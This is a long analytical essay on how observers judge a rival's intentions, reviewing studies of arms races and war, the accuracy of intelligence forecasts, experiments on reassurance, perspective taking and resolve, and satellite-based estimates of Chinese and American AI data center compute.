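Wallace's result was much too strong. He never published his measurements of arms races, and Diehl could not reproduce them. His formula could also count a buildup by one side alone as a race. Above all, he divided the two world wars into many pairs of opponents and counted each pair as a separate case, so a single war could count several times as support for his result.

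Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as Diehl's about three times in ten, and one at least as large as Sample's about three times in 10,000. Both figures assume that the disputes are independent, which is doubtful when the same powers quarrel repeatedly. Sample's result is still the most useful of the three because she tried several measures and lists and generally found a positive link.

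In Sample's data, 12% of all disputes became wars. The rate was 26% for disputes preceded by an arms race and 8% for the rest. An observer should therefore worry more about a dispute between states that have been racing, but still expect it to end without war. More than half of the wars had no arms race before them, so the absence of a race is only mildly reassuring. In later work, Sample found that the link between arms races and war among major powers largely disappeared after 1945, a change she connected with nuclear weapons.

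All these studies begin with disputes, which creates another selection problem. If an arms race deters two rivals from starting a dispute, the case never enters the data. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) argued that earlier work could not separate the deterrent effect of arms races from their tendency to escalate disputes.

Suppose 100 pairs of rivals have arms races and 100 do not. The racing pairs have 20 disputes and the others have 60, and six disputes in each group become wars. A study that looked only at disputes would find war three times as likely after an arms race (30% against 10%), although both groups fought the same number of wars. To avoid this problem, Gibler and colleagues looked for arms races among long-term rivals whether or not they were in a dispute. They still found that racing rivals had more disputes and more wars, which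 is evidence against the idea that arms races generally deter conflict.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an arms race. Two neighbors may expand their armies in the same decade because each fears the other, or because one faces a rebellion and the other has an enemy elsewhere. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, argues that research on such pairs has reached a stalemate because motives distinguish an arms race from parallel buildups, and motives are hard to measure. The statistics therefore depend partly on a judgment about the same motives that an observer would like to infer from them.

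### Expected war as a cause of buildups

States often arm because they expect a war, so a link between arming and war does not prove that arming caused the war. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years. They compared each country with itself over time, controlling for worldwide trends and whether the country had recently been fighting. They found no statistically significant link between a country's military spending and its chance of conflict in the same year or over the next two or three years.

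Expecting a war should make governments spend more beforehand, which would create a positive link between spending and conflict even if spending had no effect. Benmelech and Monteiro argue that finding no link despite this bias is evidence that spending doesn't provoke conflict in the short run. They also found that a 12% rise in spending, about the average yearly change, went with a 2% relative reduction in the likelihood of conflict ten years later, so a 10% risk would become 9.8%. Economic growth could produce the same pattern, because it pays for a larger army and makes civil war less likely.

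The average combines democracies, where the same rise in spending went with a 3.6% reduction in long-run risk, and autocracies, where it went with a 0.84% increase. The paper suggests that autocracies are more likely to be arming for aggression. The overall decline in risk came from civil conflicts, and the country-level data showed no effect on wars between states. But countries were in conflict with another state in only 3% of the yearly observations, so an effect could easily go undetected.

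The study also found that pairs of countries with higher combined spending had less conflict ten years later. This result appears only when the measure of conflict includes indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. There was no significant effect on direct conflict between the two countries, so the claim that spending deters wars between states depends on a broad definition of conflict.

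Annual budgets are also a crude measure of a buildup. Russia could move 100,000 troops to a border without much change in its yearly spending, and a large budget increase could go to pensions. A null result for budgets therefore provides very little evidence about massed forces.

A government deciding whether to arm needs to know whether buildups cause wars, but an observer trying to predict a rival's behavior only needs to know whether buildups and wars are correlated. If states arm because they plan to fight, estimates of arming's effect on war will be biased, but arming will be a better warning sign.

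Even so, an arms race may add little to what an observer already knows. Toby Rider's 2013 paper *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* found that races are most likely where states already compete over something important. Suppose that 20% of territorial disputes and 5% of other disputes become wars, whether or not the states race. Suppose also that races accompany half of the territorial disputes and a tenth of the others, and that there are twice as many of the others. War would then follow 16% of disputes with a race and 8% of those without one, but only because races are more common in territorial disputes. An observer who already knew whether a dispute was over territory would learn nothing more about the risk of war from the race.

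Crises last weeks instead of years, and moves made during them are closer to the signals that game theorists study. In a 2013 study of coercive threats, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that the target gave way more often when the challenger mobilized its forces after making a demand. This fits Slantchev's argument that mobilization can win a concession and so avoid a war. It is weaker evidence that the mobilization itself persuaded the target, because governments probably mobilize most readily over the issues they care about most, and the target may already have known how much the challenger cared.

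### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Intelligence agencies seldom score the accuracy of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, these analysts gave numerical probabilities for many of their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. One analyst gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

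The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 1,514 were forecasts with a numerical probability and a clear outcome. In 94% of these, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The analysts were somewhat underconfident, since events they called likely happened more often than they had predicted. Senior analysts did better than junior ones, and analysts were more cautious when questions were difficult and when they were important.

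Mandel and Barnes checked whether the exclusions had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074. Adding the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes raised this to 0.090, and treating vague wording such as "could" as 50% raised it to 0.097, but both are still good scores.

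The study also left out conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the judgments and are hard to score when the condition is never met. The omission matters because a rival's plans are often conditional too.

A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely." Accuracy was again very good, and the study found no evidence that the analysts had mainly chosen easy topics.

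Outsiders can forecast well too. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) describes a two-year tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The same people tended to do well throughout. Training in probability helped, as did working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. The participants were more intelligent and better informed than the general public, so the results do not show how well ordinary people forecast.

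It is less clear whether prediction markets, in which people bet on events, are more accurate than written intelligence reports. In a 2018 study, a market inside the American intelligence community was more accurate than the probabilities that readers inferred from intelligence reports. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* pointed out that the readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's. The probabilities they inferred from the reports also closely matched their own opinions, so the study may have measured the readers' judgment as much as the reports' accuracy.

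### What overall accuracy hides

An analyst can have high overall accuracy and still miss every surprise attack. Suppose two analysts each make 1,000 forecasts about whether a country will be attacked in the next six months, and ten attacks occur. The first always predicts no attack and is right 99% of the time. The second predicts eight of the ten attacks but raises 40 false alarms. The second analyst is far more useful, despite being right only 95.8% of the time.

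The Brier score has the same weakness when it covers only rare events. The analyst who always puts the chance of attack at zero would score 0.010, much better than the Canadians' 0.074, despite having no skill. The Canadian result is more meaningful because the events were not rare. The variation in outcomes implies that about 40% or 60% of the forecast events occurred. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence of how well the analysts would have predicted attacks, which the study did not score separately.

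The analysts' scale was also too coarse for rare events. The lowest step above zero was 10%, so an analyst who thought the chance of war had risen from 1% to 5% could not record the change. Mandel and Barnes found that making the numbers more extreme, which included changing every 10% to zero, brought forecasts closer to outcomes on average. But if the forecast about an offensive war were changed from 10% to zero, a government that mobilizes at a 10% chance of attack would get no warning.

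A fairer test would measure how many attacks the analysts predicted, how many false alarms they raised and how early they warned. It would need a long record, because even 199 events would include only about two attacks if attacks made up 1% of them. Attackers also try to deceive forecasters, which happens less with elections and budget votes.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, believed that social science would let scholars forecast human behavior much better than before. Scoblic (2018), in *Beacon and Warning*, judges the office's record decidedly mixed. In its best-known failure, the office concluded in September 1962 that Moscow was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. Kent later defended the reasoning, arguing that Khrushchev had made the greater misjudgment.

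## Experiments on how people read a rival's moves

Archives show what leaders believed after a rival's move, but not what Carter would have believed if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Experiments come closer to making that comparison because the researcher decides which participants see which move. They are less realistic, though, because the participants are usually students or members of the public who can lose a few dollars at most.

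### Reassurance in the laboratory

According to Kydd's model, two security seekers can always come to trust each other if the first concession is the right size. Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. In each game they paired two people at random and gave each the incentives of either a security seeker or a greedy state. Participants knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was a security seeker (one-third, one-half or two-thirds). Both chose whether to cooperate, saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type and then chose again.

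In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents if only the partner cooperated, 33 cents if neither did, and nothing if only the security seeker did. A greedy player earned 67 cents if both cooperated and $1 if only the partner did. First-round stakes ranged from a fifth of these amounts to double. Participants earned another 50 cents for correctly guessing their partner's type, which gave them a reason to think about it. Each session lasted 24 to 43 games.

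The results were in the direction Kydd predicted. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate. At the lowest stakes, greedy players often cooperated too, and security seekers made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves. Their share rose to nearly 85% at the highest stakes, but fewer of them risked cooperating. Given even starting odds, a cooperative move therefore had a likelihood ratio of less than 1.5 at the lowest stakes and more than 5 at the highest. Participants' trust also rose more after a costlier concession.

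But pairs cooperated much less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that pairs of security seekers will always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, they did so just over 40% of the time at the stakes that produced the most cooperation. Even when each had a two-thirds chance of facing another security seeker, the highest rate was 54%. When the chance was one-third, 60% to 80% of pairs failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes. These results count against Kydd's claim that security seekers can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at the start, but they don't refute his mathematics, because the range of concessions that work is already narrow when trust is low.

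Some of the caution cost participants money. With high trust and first-round stakes at 60% of second-round stakes, security seekers who cooperated at once earned 91 cents on average, while those who did not earned 65 cents. Yet across the conditions in which cooperating was the better choice, security seekers refused 43% of the time. Those who refused also learned less when their partner cooperated. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%.

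Yoder and Haynes conclude that some but not all people assume the worst about others, much as Rosato and Mearsheimer recommend that states do. Participants may instead have been justifying themselves. They stated their beliefs after making their own first move, and someone who has just betrayed a partner has a reason to think badly of that partner. The 50 cents paid for a correct guess should have limited this but may not have eliminated it.

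The game made trust easier in some ways than it is for governments, because players knew the true chance that their partner was a security seeker, understood the payoffs and always saw the partner's move correctly. It also made trust harder, because players could not talk and were paired at random for each game, whereas governments can negotiate with the same rival for decades. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often reassurance fails between governments. The finding that trust depends on the size of the concession is more likely to carry over.

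### Small mobilizations and large withdrawals

Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, tested whether people give hostile and friendly moves the same weight. In a survey experiment, a representative sample of the American public took another state's mobilization of a small proportion of its army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not take the removal of even a large proportion as conciliatory. Kim attributes the difference to negativity bias, a tendency to give bad news more weight than good news.

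Such a bias could make a rival look steadily worse without any net change in its forces. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a neighbor is greedy, doubles the odds each time the neighbor mobilizes a brigade, and doesn't lower them when the brigade goes home. After three rounds, the observer will put the chance at 67%, although the neighbor has no more brigades mobilized than at the start.

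Some of the asymmetry may be sound reasoning, however, because a greedy state can withdraw troops and then send them back, as Russia did in 2021. Suppose greedy states carry out small mobilizations three times as often as security seekers do, while security seekers make large withdrawals only one and a half times as often as greedy states. An unbiased observer would then react more strongly to the mobilization. To establish a bias, an experimenter would have to know how often each type of state makes each move and check whether people react more than those frequencies justify. Yoder and Haynes could measure the frequencies from their players' choices. Still, an unbiased observer in this example would give a large withdrawal some weight, whereas even a large one did not convince Kim's respondents.

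Reassurance also persuades some people more than others. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, found that reassuring signals were most likely to change the minds of those who needed reassurance least, which moved hawks and doves further apart. The skeptics seem to have treated the concession itself as weaker evidence of good intentions, besides being more suspicious to begin with. *Knowing Intentions* (2024), which uses survey experiments in the United States and China, likewise argues that prior beliefs about how aggressive a state is can independently affect how credible its signals seem.

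This is a problem for a government trying to calm a rival. In theory, it should make a concession that a greedy state would not make, but the rival's hawks may doubt that any concession meets that test. They may have a reason for doubt if they think a greedy state would give up little by making the concession. The experiment shows that the signal failed to persuade the hawks, who were the most important audience, but it does not show whether their skepticism was mistaken.

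### Imagining the other side's view

Jervis thought that states underestimate how threatening they look. Kertzer reports in *Research*, a summary of his publications, that an obvious remedy, imagining how things look to the rival, can make matters worse. He, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this remedy, which psychologists call perspective taking, in a paired survey experiment on the public in China and the United States for a 2024 article. They prompted some respondents to consider the other country's perspective and compared the policies that people supported.

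Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, with more in China. Perspective taking changed people's policy preferences, but often toward escalation. The direction depended on what they already believed about the adversary, so the same exercise could make one person more conciliatory and another more aggressive.

One explanation is that people imagine a rival's thoughts based on what they already believe about the rival. An American who believes that China wants to dominate Asia will picture an ambitious official in Beijing, rather than a frightened one, working out how to get around American bases, and this will make the danger more vivid. In three other experiments, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found that perspective taking strengthened the existing leanings of both hawks and doves.

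Perspective taking can increase fear even when it is accurate. In the stag hunt described earlier, a security seeker held back only if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival is a security seeker, and assumes that any security seeker will hold back. The government then holds back too. But when it considers the rival's point of view, it realizes, correctly, that the rival sees a 40% chance that the government is greedy. At those odds, even a security seeker would arm, so the government should now expect the rival to arm whatever the rival's motives. This gives the government a reason to arm, but also a reason to try reassurance first if it can find a concession that the rival would believe.

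*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, by Casler and Groves, reports more encouraging results from an experiment on nearly 5,000 American citizens. Some received a cue to consider the perspective of China or India before giving their views on international cooperation. The cue increased support, but mainly among independents and moderate Republicans. The two studies' results may differ partly because of what they asked about, since thinking about what another country wants from a joint project is less alarming than thinking about what it wants from its navy.

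*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyzes survey and experimental data from China and the United States, found that perspective taking reduced support for escalation. Very little of the reduction came from changes in how people perceived the security dilemma, and nationalism was a more consistent predictor of hawkish views. Lower average support is compatible with the 2024 study if perspective taking calmed many people and alarmed some. But the average effect depends on the analysis, so it would be rash to tell governments that perspective taking prevents spirals or that it causes them. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US defense monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns of the risks of using perspective taking to correct misperception.

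### Trying to understand and succeeding

The case for perspective taking assumes that people who try to understand a rival's fears will get them roughly right. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) tested this on 839 Americans, using climate change and illegal immigration instead of a foreign rival. Half the participants gave their own views, rating how relevant nine possible harms were to them, such as physical injury or financial loss, and how strongly they felt ten emotions. The other half answered the same questions the way they thought people worried about the issue would.

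Worried people disagree about why they are worried, so no single answer was correct. Landau-Wells reduced the nine ratings to three underlying dimensions and drew a boundary around the answers that worried people had given. A guess counted as accurate if it fell inside that boundary. She then generated 500 sets of random answers to see how accurate random guessing would be.

| Participants guessing why others felt threatened | Illegal immigration | Climate change |
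|---|---|---|
| Those who also thought the issue at least moderately dangerous | 80% accurate | 86% accurate |
| Those who did not | 60% accurate | 59% accurate |

People who did not share the worry did no better than chance. On immigration, almost half of the 500 sets of random guesses were more accurate than theirs. Yet they were not answering at random, because their wrong guesses fell closer to the boundary than random ones did. They had tried, but with the wrong picture of the worried person in mind. The difference between them and people who shared the worry remained after Landau-Wells accounted for partisanship and ideology. Asking participants to think about the worried people's emotions first did not significantly improve their guesses.

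Participants who shared the worry could have scored well simply by reporting their own fears, since the answers that set the boundary came from people like them. Their success is therefore less impressive than it looks. In the security dilemma, the hard task is to understand why a rival fears one's own country. An American general who does not think the United States is dangerous is in the position of the participants who did not share the worry, and they did no better than chance.

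The study compared people's guesses only with random numbers, not with guesses made without effort, so it cannot show how much trying helps. It also did not involve an adversary. Foreign rivals hide their views, which should make the task harder, but an intelligence service may know a good deal about a particular leader, which should make it easier. The task also required much less precision than working out why one general secretary feels threatened, because a guess had to match only the range of a varied group.

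### Judging resolve, alone and in groups

Observers seem to judge resolve in a way that is closer to what theorists expect. In *How do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo ran a conjoint experiment, which shows people descriptions whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect. Members of the American public relied heavily on a country's capabilities, its stakes in the dispute, its signals and its past actions, and the researchers called these respondents "intuitive deterrence theorists."

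Respondents gave weight to capabilities, whereas leaders in the archives seldom cited a rival's buildup when explaining their view of its aims. This may be because the experiment asked about resolve rather than long-term aims. A strong army gives a state a better chance of winning, and so a reason to stand firm, whatever it wants. People can therefore sensibly use a buildup to judge resolve while doubting that it reveals a long-term aim. Another possible reason is that a conjoint experiment shows every respondent a list that includes capabilities, while a president in a crisis may not be thinking about them.

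Respondents thought that democracies were less resolved than autocracies. This goes against a well-known extension of signaling theory, which holds that if audience costs make threats credible, democracies should have an advantage because their leaders answer to voters. The theory could still describe how democratic leaders behave, but voters' power to punish a leader does not make a threat more credible to a rival who doesn't believe in that power.

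In a 2016 study of audience costs, Kertzer and Brutger found that people punish leaders both for going back on a threat and for having made it at all. The second penalty applies whether or not the leader carries out the threat, so it works like a sunk cost and gives the leader no extra reason to follow through. Earlier experiments that counted both penalties together may have exaggerated how much voters care about consistency.

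Leaders rarely make these judgments alone. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes compared individuals with small groups in a large experiment. The groups started with significantly higher estimates of the adversary's resolve and changed them less in response to new information, including costly signals.

An example with invented numbers shows when this would matter. Suppose an individual starts by putting the chance that an adversary is resolved at 50%, and a group starts at 60%. Both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, but the group treats it as if the ratio were 1.5. If the evidence points toward resolve, the individual ends at 75% and the group at 69%, a small difference. If equally strong evidence points the other way, the individual falls to 25% but the group only to 50%. Such a group would be slowest to notice that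 an adversary was ready to compromise.

Overestimating resolve does not always lead to conflict, because a committee that thinks its adversary will fight may offer concessions to avoid a war rather than prepare for one.

Discussion does not seem to remove other errors either. In three group experiments published in 2022, Kertzer, Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Wayne studied people's tendencies to undervalue a proposal because an adversary made it, to assume that harmful acts are deliberate, and to gamble to avoid a loss, all of which favor hawkish choices. Groups were as prone to these tendencies as individuals. Neither having a leader nor having more diverse members significantly helped. This counts against Slantchev's view that the small groups who decide in a crisis are unlikely to make systematic mistakes.

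### Whether power makes people feel safer

Arming may not make a state feel safer. *The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence that people who feel powerful see more danger. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbor was six months from its first nuclear bomb. They all read that there was a 10% chance that the neighbor would eventually use nuclear weapons against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful and that an attack had a 90% chance of destroying the neighbor's program. The rest read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10% chance of success. Participants leading the more powerful country rated the threat about 0.25 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than the others did.

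A similar experiment in May 2024 surveyed 1,434 American adults and added a weak country, whose attack had a 5% chance of success. People leading the powerful country agreed more than those leading the weak one that the neighbor had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more willing to bomb the neighbor, by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale.

According to *The Damocles Delusion*, power leads people to rely on instinct and prior belief instead of examining the evidence. The Beijing results fit this explanation, since power had a larger effect on people who already thought other countries often had aggressive intentions toward China. An experiment in the United States also fits, since time pressure made people more likely to see China as a serious threat. In related work, Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that intuition leads people to favor standing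 firm, while careful thought leads them to favor diplomacy. If so, a crisis with little time to think would push leaders toward the deterrence model even when the spiral model fits.

The evidence that feeling powerful makes people see more threat is stronger than the evidence that instinctive thinking is the reason. One of the three questions used to measure instinctive thinking in the American experiment asked whether it would be better to take risky military action now than to face possible losses later. Someone with a 90% chance of success could say yes after careful thought. The treatment also combined general power with a workable plan of attack, so people may have seen more danger because they could do something about it. An earlier experiment by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found the reverse effect, with people perceiving less threat when told that their side was militarily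 stronger. The effects on perceived threat are also small, so it is too early to conclude that arming generally makes a government more afraid, though a government should not assume that a stronger army will calm its own hawks.

### Students, voters and officials

*The Damocles Delusion* also draws on a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite in Moscow, including legislators, military officers, officials, journalists, academics and business people. Those who thought that Russian power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. Because these beliefs were not randomly assigned, both could come from the same official account of a resurgent and besieged Russia, although the result held after controlling for membership in the ruling party. American Cold War documents also tend to mention threats near words for American strength, but a report comparing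 two arsenals would do that whatever its writer felt.

Experiments on elites provide firmer evidence because the researcher controls what they see. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands raised the members' estimates of a state's resolve, as Fearon's theory predicts. But members differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were related to their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. Elite decision-makers who took part in a version of the conjoint study interpreted costly signals much as the American public did, and also thought democracies were less resolved.

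The results can be set against what signaling theory predicts:

| Prediction | Students and the public | Political elites |
|---|---|---|
| Costlier signals are more convincing | Yes for resolve and in the reassurance game, but even a large withdrawal failed to convince Americans | Yes for resolve |
| Different observers draw the same conclusion from a signal | No, reassurance mainly reached people who were already less worried | No, Knesset members differed with their outlook |
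| Democracies find it easier to show resolve | No, people thought them less resolved | No |
| Security seekers can build trust however little they start with | Only partly | None of these experiments tested it |

The last row is the biggest gap, because the strongest evidence on reassurance comes from undergraduates playing for a dollar. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials are probably more rational than students, so the effects that matched the theory should hold for officials too. By the same argument, officials might cooperate more than the students did, in which case the discouraging numbers would be too pessimistic. Alex Mintz and colleagues had earlier found that students and military officers differed in their choices and in how they handled uncertainty, but their study used realistic policy scenarios, where experience can matter more than in an abstract game.

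Broader evidence suggests that the gap between elites and the public is modest. Kertzer analyzed 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both groups and concluded in 2022 that political scientists exaggerate the difference in how they make decisions. Many differences in their attitudes came from the makeup of the elite rather than from expertise. The pairs cover political behavior broadly, so they do not show how an intelligence chief would interpret an armored division on the border.

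The experimental setting may matter more than who takes part. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated several well-known survey experiments, varying the amount of detail. Making a scenario hypothetical did not substantially change the results, but adding context weakened the treatment effects. Officials have far more context than any survey respondent, so a single mobilization or concession should affect their judgments less. They also have to work out what the rival has done, whereas experimenters tell participants.

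Experts on China may be slow to change their views for the same reason. In a pilot study described by War on the Rocks, experts considered how they would see China today if supposed turning points in its relations with the United States had gone differently. They said their assessments of its intentions, and the probability they gave to an invasion of Taiwan, would have changed little. The experts may be too attached to their views, or those events may have revealed very little about China. Their answers fit either explanation, and they are guesses about what the experts would have believed if events had gone differently.

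## What outsiders can observe of a rival's AI program

Data centers are the natural place to start when observing a foreign AI program, because they are too big to hide. Much of the public evidence about them comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute the largest sites hold.

### From cooling fans to computing power

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts find AI data centers through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. From above, the data centers look much like warehouses, except for the rows of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, the line of backup generators and the substation nearby.

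The cooling units are the most useful clue, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then make two calculations:

power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power needed per chip

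The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The power per chip includes the chip's share of server and network power. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed gives the site's compute. Epoch expresses this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit stated how much water the towers could handle, which works out to almost the same figure. Few sites allow such a good check, and each step has its own errors:

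| Step | Evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a building is running | Moving fans, water vapor, parked cars | A running building may be partly empty |
| Cooling to power | Type, number and size of cooling units | By the product specifications, the estimate could be off by a factor of two either way |
| Checking the power | Generators, substations, permits | Plans change, and some sites have less backup power than they use at their peak |
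| Power to chips | Chip sales and known owners | The site may hold a different chip |
| Chips to compute | Manufacturers' data sheets | These give the top speed, which chips rarely sustain |

Epoch's cooling estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figure where one was available for comparison. Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch first estimated 1,500 MW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, and its analysts later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

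Where local governments publish permits, they are most useful for judging what a company plans to build, but they can lag behind what is on the ground. When campaigners sued the developer xAI in April 2026 over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, they believed it had 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks such projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.

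Outsiders can also use images to correct a company's claims. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 site was the first training cluster to reach 1,000 MW. Epoch could find cooling for only about 350 MW, according to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил*.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Epoch AI's best-known comparison of Chinese and American data centers dates from 6 November 2026. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data center, which SpaceX now owns.

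Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the site building by building. Huawei began clearing land in October 2023. In March 2026, the cooling towers on Building 4 gave off no visible vapor and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch did not yet count it as running. By August, Epoch had found three buildings running, partly from the colored streaks that turning fans leave in satellite images. It estimated their power at 42, 45 and 83 MW, or 170 MW in all.

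Epoch converted power into a chip count using Huawei's sales and the delay between sale and installation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the analysis, puts the result at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 76% of the rated speed of an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and the 910Bs bring the total to roughly 81,000. The estimate is at least compatible with Huawei's output, since Tom's Hardware reports that the company shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, about seven times as many as Horinger would need.

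Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the American site at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 MW. This estimate is firmer because SpaceX described its processors in the filing for its stock market listing, and the visible cooling roughly matches the filing.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 1,175 | 41% |
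| Total H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |

Horinger is therefore much closer to Colossus 2 in electricity than in computing. If the power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4, Horinger has between 5% and 10% of Colossus 2's computing. Epoch also assumed that about 76% of the racks hold equipment, which is a reported average for the surrounding district. Full racks would raise the share to just under 10%. The assumption about chips matters most, because the share would be 18% if the same 170 MW powered Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. However, Huawei has an obvious reason to use its own chips in its own data center.

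Xataka mentions a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators, which support Epoch's estimate of the site's power but can't confirm which chips are inside. Even allowing for any plausible combination of errors in these estimates, Horinger would not match Colossus 2.

The 7% figure compares two sites, so it is a poor measure of the gap between two countries. Horinger isn't the largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's database. Epoch's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents, which would be 11% of Colossus 2.

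### Compute that satellites miss

Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%. Smaller sites are the hardest to find, but together they can hold a lot of compute. According to official figures in *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, a news report from Bulgaria's 24 часа, China had 52 centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each in September 2026. Together, those centers had at least 520,000 chips, more than four times as many as Horinger.

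Counting chips instead of buildings avoids this problem, but smuggling makes the count uncertain. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

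ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented machines to estimate that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague working separately for ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI services and training runs would need, and got nearly the same number. This agreement is only limited support for the figure, because the second estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of China's chips in use at any moment. It divided 558,000 H100-equivalents by a share of 20%, whereas 10% would have given 5.6 million and 30% would have given 1.9 million. ChinaTalk claims to be right only within an order of magnitude.

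Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries, which satellite images of China can't show. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expects the number rented abroad to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, though tighter American rules could change that.

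Even when the owner and user are in the same country, renting makes it harder to tell who uses a data center. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not establish who uses it. SpaceX owns the chips at an older site in Memphis, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of them. An analyst who judged by ownership would have attributed the compute to the wrong developer. At Bayin Ulanqab, Epoch identifies ByteDance only as the possible owner and user.

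Satellite images also can't show whether a data center is training new models or serving customers, because the same chips can do both. As with the Russian barracks near Finland, the images show much more about the site's capacity than about its use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. From above, this would look like preparation for a very large training run, but TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models for users and has no current plans to train on them.

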